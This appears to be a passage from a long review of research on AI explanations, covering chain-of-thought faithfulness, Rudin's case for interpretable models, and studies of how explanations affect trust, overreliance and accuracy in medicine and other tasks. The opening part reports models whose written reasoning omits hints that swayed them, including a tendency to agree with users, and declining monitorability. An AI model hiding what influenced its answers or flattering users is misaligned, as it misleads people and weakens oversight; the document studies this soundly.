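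For hints that rely on a model's tendency to agree with people, the rate was only 53.9%. A doctor might ask an assistant, "This looks harmless to me, doesn't it?" If her question influences the answer, the reasoning may well not show it, and she will then count her own opinion twice.

Users may also see less than the researchers did, because many products hide or collapse the models' working text. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in that text in about 87.5% of cases, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. These figures are approximate because a keyword search misses unusual wording and can count passing mentions. Even the more careful method leaves considerable uncertainty. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

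*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that the outputs of models trained to reason in writing were significantly more likely to mention what had influenced them than those of models without that training. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence even when it is incomplete. If the text mentions a pen mark, the doctor has learned something, but if it doesn't, she can't conclude that the pen mark played no part.

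Models may write out less of their reasoning in future. Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, makes models better at solving problems without written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). This ability will probably grow as models improve, even if no developer aims for it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

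### Wrong reasons for right advice

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an unfaithful or false explanation does harm even when the advice is right. In the online study, 160 people identified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They first classified six photographs alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of help, then six more alone. Finally, they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness.

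The AI's advice was always right. The wrong explanations described features of another style, but the researchers chose features visible in the photograph, so participants could not spot the mistake just by glancing at the building.

| Help with the twelve photographs | Right with this help | Right afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
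| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen the advice alone. Their descriptions also scored lower than those of the other two groups, but these differences could be due to chance. Their later accuracy was nine percentage points below that of people who had seen correct explanations, which could also be due to chance. The paper's abstract says that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, which is a stronger claim than these comparisons support. However, with only 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

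The damage to people's understanding is still worrying because an employer would struggle to notice it. A clinic that checked only whether the classifier's results were right would have found nothing wrong in this experiment, even though a junior doctor might have learned from the overlay to look for the wrong signs and would take that habit to her next job. In *Imperfections of XAI*, a study of 136 people identifying birds, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found that wrong explanations also affected how people relied on the advice and how well they did with it.

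### The case for using only interpretable models

Some researchers would avoid these problems by using models that need no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An interpretable model, in her sense, is one whose own workings people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points system. Her argument is roughly this:

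1. In serious decisions, people need to know what a model's output is really based on.
2. A separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would amount to the model itself, and nobody would need the original.
3. People who rely on such explanations will therefore sometimes be wrong about what the model is doing.
4. For many serious decisions, an interpretable model can be just as accurate.
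5. Therefore people should use interpretable models for those decisions.

Rudin's main example comes from American criminal justice, where courts have used a secret commercial formula called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She presents a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. In data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check whether the court has his age and record right, and a critic can object to the use of sex as a factor, without asking anyone for an explanation. Rudin adds that companies have little incentive to look for such models, because they can't easily charge for something so simple.

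The pneumonia predictions also support her case. Researchers noticed the dangerous pattern for patients with asthma because it appeared among the readable rules that another program had learned from the same data. They then had reason to suspect that the neural network had learned it too.

The second premise works well against explanations that try to imitate the whole model with a simpler one, but it doesn't rule out every explanation. If the imitation disagrees with the original on one case in ten, the user may get a reason for a decision that the original did not make. However, a partial explanation can still be true. "The score falls from 80 to 50 without the pen mark" is exactly right about the classifier, and a doctor can use it without understanding the whole model. She may still draw a wrong conclusion from it, as with the uncoloured blotches.

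The fourth premise is most plausible when the data consist of a few meaningful facts, such as age and previous offences. A photograph consists of millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone. For images, Rudin proposes a type of neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and bases its decision on the resemblance. Such a network could show the doctor that one corner of a mole resembles a corner of a known melanoma, and this comparison would be part of the actual calculation. But the network still learns its own measure of resemblance, which nobody can read. It may match two corners because of their lighting while the doctor assumes that it matched their colour. For open-ended work such as summarising a referral letter, no interpretable model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

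People can also fail to understand a model that is interpretable in principle. Three rules are easy to follow, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient could not work through 300. She also has to know enough medicine to recognise a bad rule, such as the one about asthma.

Rudin's proposals are more modest than her title. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain serious decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. This is hard to argue with, since the opaque model would then have no benefit for patients that makes up for its opacity. She also proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model be required to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. For the mole classifier, that would mean telling clinics how many melanomas a simpler version flagged, so that they could weigh the difference against the benefit of being able to follow the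 simpler version's reasoning.

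## What explanations do to trust and decisions

Even a faithful explanation helps patients only if the doctor makes better decisions with it. To test this, researchers have to compare people who see an AI's output and an explanation with people who see the output alone. Comparing them with people who get no help doesn't isolate the explanation's effect, because the output may account for most of the improvement. A clinic that gave its doctors the mole classifier and its overlay might catch many more melanomas even if the overlay contributed nothing.

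### How much explanations add to the output

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles that made one or both of these comparisons. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) Every task had right and wrong answers, and the measure was the share that people got right.

| People with an AI's output and an explanation, compared with | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
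|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with the output only, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| People with the output only, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| People with the output only, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. This lets researchers combine results from tests of different length and difficulty. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where people judged the prices of used cars, the standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points. With that spread, a difference of 0.52 means people with an AI and explanations get six more answers right out of 100 than people with no help. The difference of 0.09 from adding explanations to an AI's output means one more right answer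 out of 100, and a difference of 0.05 means about one more out of 170.

These figures mean that, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an AI and explanations will outscore a randomly chosen person with no help about 64% of the time. The person with explanations will outscore someone who sees only the AI's output 52.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if explanations made no difference.

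Even the average of 0.09 may be too high, because studies at higher risk of bias reported larger benefits from explanations. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by looking at problems such as unclear random assignment and the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. Without the four studies at high risk, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for overlays and other feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the circumstances, but the results only partly support this. Without five unusual results, the studies differed little more than chance would predict, and their average effect was 0.10. Removing outliers is bound to make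 the rest look more alike, but there is little sign that large harms in some studies cancelled out large benefits in others.

An effect this small is also hard to detect in a single experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group, and none of the experiments described below had nearly that many. When one of them shows no significant effect on accuracy, the result rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

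### Why the early results looked better

Until about 2020, many researchers believed that experiments had shown the value of explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed those experiments and noted that the AI alone would have done better than people did with its help. Three of the paper's examples are below.

| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
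|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 74.6% right | 87.0% right |
| Predicting people's income bracket | 65% right | 73% right | 75% right |
| Predicting house prices | $331,000 average error | $232,000 average error | $200,000 average error |

In these experiments, explanations could have raised accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often. A flattering portrayal of the AI's developers might have had the same effect.

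Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant, so that people could improve only by choosing well when to follow it. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the most influential words.

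People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, whether or not they saw explanations. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing the AI's confidence. They often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the net change was small.

The highlighted reviews suggest how this happens. One beer review opened with praise and ended with criticism. If only the praise was highlighted, a reader could easily stop there and agree that the review was positive. In a pilot study, also highlighting the words that supported the other answer made people less likely to follow wrong outputs, but it did not raise their overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues then tried highlighting support for the other answer only when the AI was unsure, and this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

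Because of this paper, researchers who want to show that explanations help people judge an AI's outputs now have to report what people do when the AI is wrong.

### Trust can rise while accuracy barely moves

Explanations have a stronger link with trust than with accuracy. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025) and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper.

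If all 90 studies had compared equal groups with and without explanations, this correlation would correspond to a standardised difference of about 0.4, more than four times Haag's figure for accuracy. The comparison is rough because the studies and methods differ. The correlation also doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may find it easier to understand.

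People's beliefs about who built a tool can affect their trust more than explanations do. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed that researchers had built it, not a company seeking profit.

Trust can rise without much effect on accuracy because a user who trusts a system more tends to follow its wrong outputs more as well as its right ones. The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* allows a fairly exact calculation. Its 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the rate at which they followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They rejected wrong advice no more often than before. For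 every 100 cars, this works out as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people followed (out of 75) | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| Wrong advice that people rejected (out of 25) | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Right decisions (out of 100) | 62.4 | 65.4 |
| Right decisions if they had always followed the AI | 75 | 75 |

The three extra right decisions are a real benefit. Participants rejected too much good advice, and their rejections were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. But the size of the benefit depends on how accurate the AI is. If people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as these participants did, explanations would have added about four right decisions per 100 with an AI that was right 90% of the time, and only about one with an AI that was right half the time.

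Explanations can also make people too confident in an answer. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

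Matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence may be a partial remedy. When Steyvers and colleagues did this in the same experiments, people made more accurate estimates and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The problem therefore seems to lie partly in how language models write, because readers have no reason to treat a guess differently from a fact when the model explains both in the same assured tone.

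### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Revealing an explanation after the prediction shows most clearly what the explanation adds. Cohen and colleagues did this in their experiment with visual puzzles. After seeing the AI's answer, the 27 participants saw an explanation and could change their own answer once more. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap of the puzzle.

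| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Accuracy stayed at 33.7% in the cases where the AI was wrong, though it should have risen if explanations exposed mistakes.

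However, the rise in confidence was small, and so was the group. People who have already answered the same puzzle twice may also be reluctant to change their minds a third time. Cohen and colleagues avoided this repetition in a follow-up where 100 students each answered once, with one kind of help or none. Students with no help got 24.6% right. The four groups with an AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and neither kind of explanation gave a significant advantage over the AI's answer alone.

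In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on everyday questions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a short table of facts and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three quarters also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

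Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions. In an unplanned analysis, much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. This is what one would expect if explanations make an AI more convincing in general, but an unplanned analysis needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

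The extremely persuasive text seems to have persuaded people less than the neutral text did, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lead people to follow the AI more and make worse decisions. It also made people much slower to answer, even though timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared. Participants may have found the exaggerated language suspicious. If so, a provider's calm, reasonable explanations could produce more overreliance than explanations that oversell its product.

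One result from Cohen and colleagues goes strongly against this. They gave 80 students LSAT logic questions with help from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that the model was right on 60% of them. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. The explanations raised the share of right answers that students accepted from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong answers that they replaced with the right one from 27.5% to 47.5%.

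General persuasion can't explain this result, because it would have made students accept more of the wrong answers. Each group had only 20 students, but the difference is too large to dismiss. A likely reason is that the questions were themselves arguments in words, so students could check a written argument against them. Cohen and colleagues could not confirm this, because the two experiments also used different AI models.

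### Explanations as persuasion

The MYCIN researchers wanted explanations partly to persuade users, and many of these results suggest that modern explanations work by persuasion. On this account, users take the system's ability to give reasons as a sign of competence and follow it more, whether or not the reasons for a particular output are good.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* directly tests whether people respond to such signs. Some participants saw the AI's overall advice on each car along with two separate assessments, one based on photographs and one on specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the advice was right, but people who saw it followed the advice more. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions.

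Across all the cars, people who saw the separate assessments followed right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). More information about how the AI had reached its advice made people worse at catching its errors. Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative, and outside the experiment it often is informative. Because their mistake was reasonable, a warning might not prevent it.

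In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to trace how an explanation can lead to a bad decision. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. People answered alone and then saw an AI's answer, and about half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced that answer. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

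People who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible. People who held either view were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. An employee who thinks the system is answerable for the result has less reason to check it. But once the researchers controlled for these two views, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to follow wrong advice. So transparency may help people notice errors but also make them less inclined to look. In this experiment, the second effect was larger.

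The evidence for these steps is limited. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured trust and responsibility, so they can't show that either caused the bad decisions. Participants who followed the AI's advice might have rated it as competent afterwards to justify their choice. The correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 200. The experiment therefore shows how explanations could mislead people, but it doesn't establish that they misled these participants.

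Persuasion also can't explain every effect of explanations, because people do use the content of some, as the LSAT students did. If people use the content, a weak explanation should lead them to reject more wrong outputs, whereas if they treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, they should reject fewer. Most of the experiments above found either no improvement or a decline in how often people rejected wrong outputs.

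### What people conclude about fairness

Some regulators and companies hope that explanations will expose discrimination. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment led by Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas at Austin. An AI used online biographies to predict whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override its predictions. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, while others saw ones that highlighted words related to gender.

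People who saw the job-related words often assumed that the AI was free of gender bias. People who saw the gender-related words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often. But their overrides were no more accurate, and neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than having no explanation.

The assumption about bias is natural but mistaken, because a system can treat women and men differently using only words that seem relevant to the job if women and men tend to describe the same work differently. An explanation that highlights "she" also does not show that this particular prediction is wrong. Participants seem to have judged the AI's fairness by what the highlighted words were about, and an employer or provider could choose those words with that in mind.

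The mole classifier could mislead doctors in a similar way. An overlay that marks an irregular border looks medically sensible on any skin, but it can't show whether the tool misses more melanomas on dark skin. A doctor has to look for that in the instructions.

Explanations that address fairness directly may do a little better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), such explanations slightly improved the parole decisions people made with an AI's help, but did not significantly reduce automation bias. The researchers suggest that people moved their decisions towards the values built into the explanations. If so, the result depends on who chose those values. Definitions of fairness can conflict, and people might follow an explanation based on a poor one just as readily.

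### Learning the limits of one's own judgement

The best evidence in favour of explanations concerns what people learn about themselves. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of four flats. For each flat, the agents could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI without seeing its prediction. Before they started, half of them saw charts of how the AI generally used features such as living space and year of construction. In a similar second experiment, 200 people who worked in finance or insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans.

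| | Estate agents without charts | Estate agents with charts | Finance workers without charts | Finance workers with charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 43.3 | 29.3 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Share of cases delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Final result | €335,426 average error | €183,929 average error | 63.2% right | 66.0% right |

Overconfidence here is the gap between how often people expected to be right and how often they were. Without the charts, the estate agents expected to come within 10% of the price for 54.2% of flats but did so for only 10.8%. The charts made the agents less confident in their own predictions, and the agents then delegated more of the flats they would have priced badly. The charts did not significantly improve the agents' own predictions or change their opinion of the AI.

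The finance experiment suggests why. The charts reduced people's confidence mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own. A lender who sees that the AI gives great weight to something she had ignored may wonder what else she has missed.

Experiments that look only at whether people accept or reject each output would miss this benefit. But the estate agents still did worse than the AI would have done alone, with an average error of €113,524. Losing confidence also helps only people who are overconfident. On the easier loans, people in an earlier test were right 80.5% of the time without help. Participants without the charts put their chance of being right at 69.8%, which was already too low, and those with the charts put it at 66.2%. On the harder loans, where people in the earlier test were right 46.2% of the time, the charts lowered confidence from 67.5% to 61.0%. The charts therefore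 made people's confidence differ more between easier and harder loans, but also made them even more underconfident on the easier ones.

The charts also differ from the explanations in the other experiments because they described how the AI worked in general, before anyone had seen the case in question, and participants never had to judge whether a particular output was right. A provider could put the same charts in the instructions for use. These experiments may therefore be better evidence for a good section on how the system works than for an overlay beside each result. For the mole classifier, a doctor might learn from such a section that the tool gives great weight to a feature she rarely looks for, and then be quicker to ask for a second opinion on moles that have it.

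### Learning and contesting decisions

Accuracy on the task at hand is a narrow measure of what explanations do. Haag points out that it leaves out decision time, effort, how well people's trust matches the system's performance, and what people learn over time. The meta-analysis also excluded experiments that gave the explanation after the task to help people with the next one. A junior doctor might benefit most from that kind of explanation.

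There is little evidence so far that explanations teach people the task. Von Zahn and colleagues tested this by having participants make some delegation decisions before seeing any details of the case. Participants could not then pick out the cases that suited them, so any improvement on the cases they kept would have to come from better predictions. The researchers found no improvement. Their participants saw the explanations only briefly, however, whereas a doctor might see an overlay every day for years. What the doctor learned would depend on whether the overlay was correct, since Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues found that wrong explanations left people with a poorer understanding of architectural styles than advice alone did.

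Accuracy experiments also test only the person who makes the decision, not the person it affects. Atf and Lewis use "explicability" to mean more than describing how a model works. It also means letting the people affected by the model's outputs understand them and, if necessary, challenge them. Counterfactuals had the lowest score in Haag's analysis, but they may be the most useful kind of explanation for a family that has been refused financial aid. A family told "with one more child in the household, you would have qualified" can see at once whether the system has miscounted their children, though the official who made the decision might learn nothing from the explanation.

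Neither meta-analysis measured this benefit. To measure it, researchers could give people right and wrong decisions about themselves, some with explanations and some without, and count how many of the wrong ones people overturned. They would also need to count the wrong decisions that people accepted, because a convincing explanation might discourage a challenge that would have succeeded.

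## When explanations help and what else does

Explanations barely improve accuracy on average, but they helped students a great deal with law-school logic questions, probably because the students could check the explanations. On this verification account, an explanation helps when checking the answer takes less effort than working it out, and so little effort that people would rather check the answer than accept it blindly.

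### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) developed and tested this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose, often without noticing, between doing the task themselves, checking the AI's answer and accepting it. In their account, people weigh the effort each option takes against their chance of being right and how much being right matters to them. Earlier researchers had often attributed overreliance instead to mental shortcuts that people can't help taking.

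Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a user who checks its answers will be right 95% of the time. Checking earns her an extra 7.5 cents per question on average, so she will check only if that seems worth the effort. If a right answer earns one cent, checking earns an extra 0.15 cents on average, and hardly anyone would bother. An explanation can change a user's choice by making the check easier or more reliable.

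The researchers had 731 people solve mazes in five studies. Each maze had four exits, one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested which to take. In most of the studies, the AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could spot the mistake.

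| What the researchers varied | What they found |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares) | Highlighted paths reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| Form of the explanation (a highlighted path or written directions such as "left, up, right") | People followed wrong suggestions more often with written directions, and about as often as with no explanation |
| How obvious the mistake was | When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version |
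| Payment for each right answer (1 cent or 50 cents) | People followed fewer wrong suggestions for 50 cents |
| The value people placed on explanations, in money | People valued explanations more in harder mazes and when they were easier to understand |

Like the highlighting, the written directions gave a complete path, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. An explanation can therefore contain everything a user needs to catch a mistake and still not help if using it takes too much work. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this is partly why earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people estimated the calories in a plate of food, and the explanation listed the AI's estimate for each ingredient. Checking the list was about as hard as estimating the calories of the whole plate.

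Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations because an unbroken path to an exit proves that the exit is right. In these studies, every wrong answer also came with a visible flaw. By contrast, an overlay on a photograph of a mole does not prove that the diagnosis is right or wrong.

Researchers could also use the account to explain any result after the fact, by saying that checking must have taken too much effort whenever an explanation failed. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on law-school logic questions, while Cohen and colleagues found a large one on questions of the same type. To predict such results, researchers need to measure the effort of checking separately. The fifth maze study partly did this by measuring how much explanations were worth to people in money.

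### Laborious decisions and unclear ones

Some decisions are hard because the facts, though quick to read, support more than one answer, unlike a large maze, which takes time to solve but has a clear answer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on decisions of this type in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose the profession of each biography's subject from a list of five. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most.

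The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without the AI's help. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8. The score is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 1 if the answers are spread evenly across all five. A biography scores 0.2 if 84% of people choose the same profession.

On the easiest biographies, people with explanations agreed with wrong predictions less often than people without them. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and reversed slightly on the hardest ones. A reader who can tell that a biography describes a surgeon will notice when the highlighted words are irrelevant, but one who can't decide between "surgeon" and "physician" has no answer of her own to compare them with.

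The evidence for this limit is fairly thin, because it comes from 14 biographies and the pattern was statistically significant for agreement with the AI but not for accuracy. Even on the easy biographies, people who saw a wrong prediction, with or without an explanation, did worse than people who saw no prediction.

In the maze and biography experiments, explanations helped with the hardest mazes and the easiest biographies. Both results make sense if explanations help when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Finding a penicillin allergy in a 40-page medical record is like solving a large maze. If an assistant reports the allergy and points to the line that mentions it, the doctor can check the claim in seconds. A diagnosis of a mole from a photograph is harder to check, like a judgement about an ambiguous biography. The doctor has already seen the whole photograph, and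 a coloured patch on it doesn't show her what a pathologist would find in the tissue.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

Two large medical experiments published in 2026 seemed to reach opposite conclusions about written explanations. In the first, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, preprint 2025), 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images or a paragraph written by a language model.

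The table shows how much each kind of help changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their answers without AI.

| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

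Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly make people more willing to follow the AI. The quality of the writing also seems to have mattered little. When the AI was right, people given written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor still did 11.7 percentage points better than people given poorly rated heatmaps.

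The written explanations rarely described features that were not in the photograph. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the two halves of the mole did not match. A lay person could see that this was true but could not judge whether it was enough to suggest cancer.

*Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of that version from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same gain and loss for written explanations, rounded to 13% and 21%. The more exact figures here, and the figures for the other kinds of help, are from the preprint.

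### How accurate the AI has to be

These results make it possible to estimate how accurate an AI must be before written explanations help lay people on average. Compared with showing the prediction and confidence alone, the explanations added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and cost 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the average effect of the explanations is:

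4.8*p* − 6.5(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%. The explanations raise average accuracy when *p* is higher than that and reduce it when *p* is lower. In the experiment the AI was right 83.3% of the time, so the explanations added 2.9 points.

An AI that is right just over 58% of the time would still do harm overall. By the same method, showing people the AI's predictions with written explanations is better than having no AI only if the AI is right more than 61% of the time. Without explanations, it must be right more than 63% of the time. If the AI were right 60% of the time, explanations would make its predictions slightly less harmful, but people would do better without the AI.

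The calculation assumes that people's responses to right and wrong advice don't change with how often the AI errs. But people might become more cautious with an AI that is often wrong if they find out about its mistakes. The figures are also uncertain because each person saw only two wrong predictions and the overall differences between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation counts all mistakes equally. Most of the AI's overall benefit came from helping people recognise harmless moles, which mainly saves them worry and unneeded appointments. For every 100 photographs, the written explanations added about four right answers when the AI was right and removed about 1.1 when it was wrong. So the explanations would do more harm than good if losing a right answer mattered more than about 3.7 times as much as gaining one. This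 seems quite likely if many of the lost answers were missed melanomas.

### Why the doctors seemed to resist bad advice

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary-care doctors a harder task, asking them to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With AI, this rose by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with them.

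Doctors gained most from the prediction and confidence alone (25.8 points) and least from written explanations (17.7 points), although this difference could be due to chance. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes the same order in the published article.

These results are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that expertise protected the doctors from the AI's mistakes, though it may well have helped. The doctors were right about one case in nine, so they had very few right answers to lose, whereas lay people were right about 70% of the time before they saw the AI's advice. A fairer test would use conditions that primary-care doctors usually recognise.

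Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, meaning those who gave no right answers in the cases the AI got wrong. These were more common among medical students than among doctors, and among people who did badly without AI. However, the count mixes deference with a lack of skill. A doctor who ignored the AI completely could easily be counted as deferential, because she would probably have missed those two or three cases anyway.

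Written explanations did have one clear benefit for the doctors. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This matters because a doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong knows which patients to refer.

### Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning

The second experiment is more favourable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

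| Output | Average length | AI's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points |
| List of five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was 7.2 percentage points larger than the gain from the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's mistakes.

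But the advice also differed. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its diagnosis step by step, it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. If that one case was the only difference, better advice could account for at most five of the 7.2 points. It would account for all five only if every radiologist got that case right with the step-by-step output and wrong with the other.

In a statistical model that accounted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists given step-by-step reasoning still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with those given the standard output.

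The researchers then looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. In these cases, radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were right 94.0% of the time and those with the standard output 89.6%, which was not a significant difference. Those with the list of five did best, at 95.8%. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most. That is a reasonable defence, but in those cases it is also hardest to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the advice.

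The evidence that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch mistakes is weaker still. They followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time with the standard output, depending on whether its explanation was right. They did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, following a wrong first diagnosis at least 63% of the time. Compared with the standard output, step-by-step reasoning most clearly helped radiologists follow right diagnoses.

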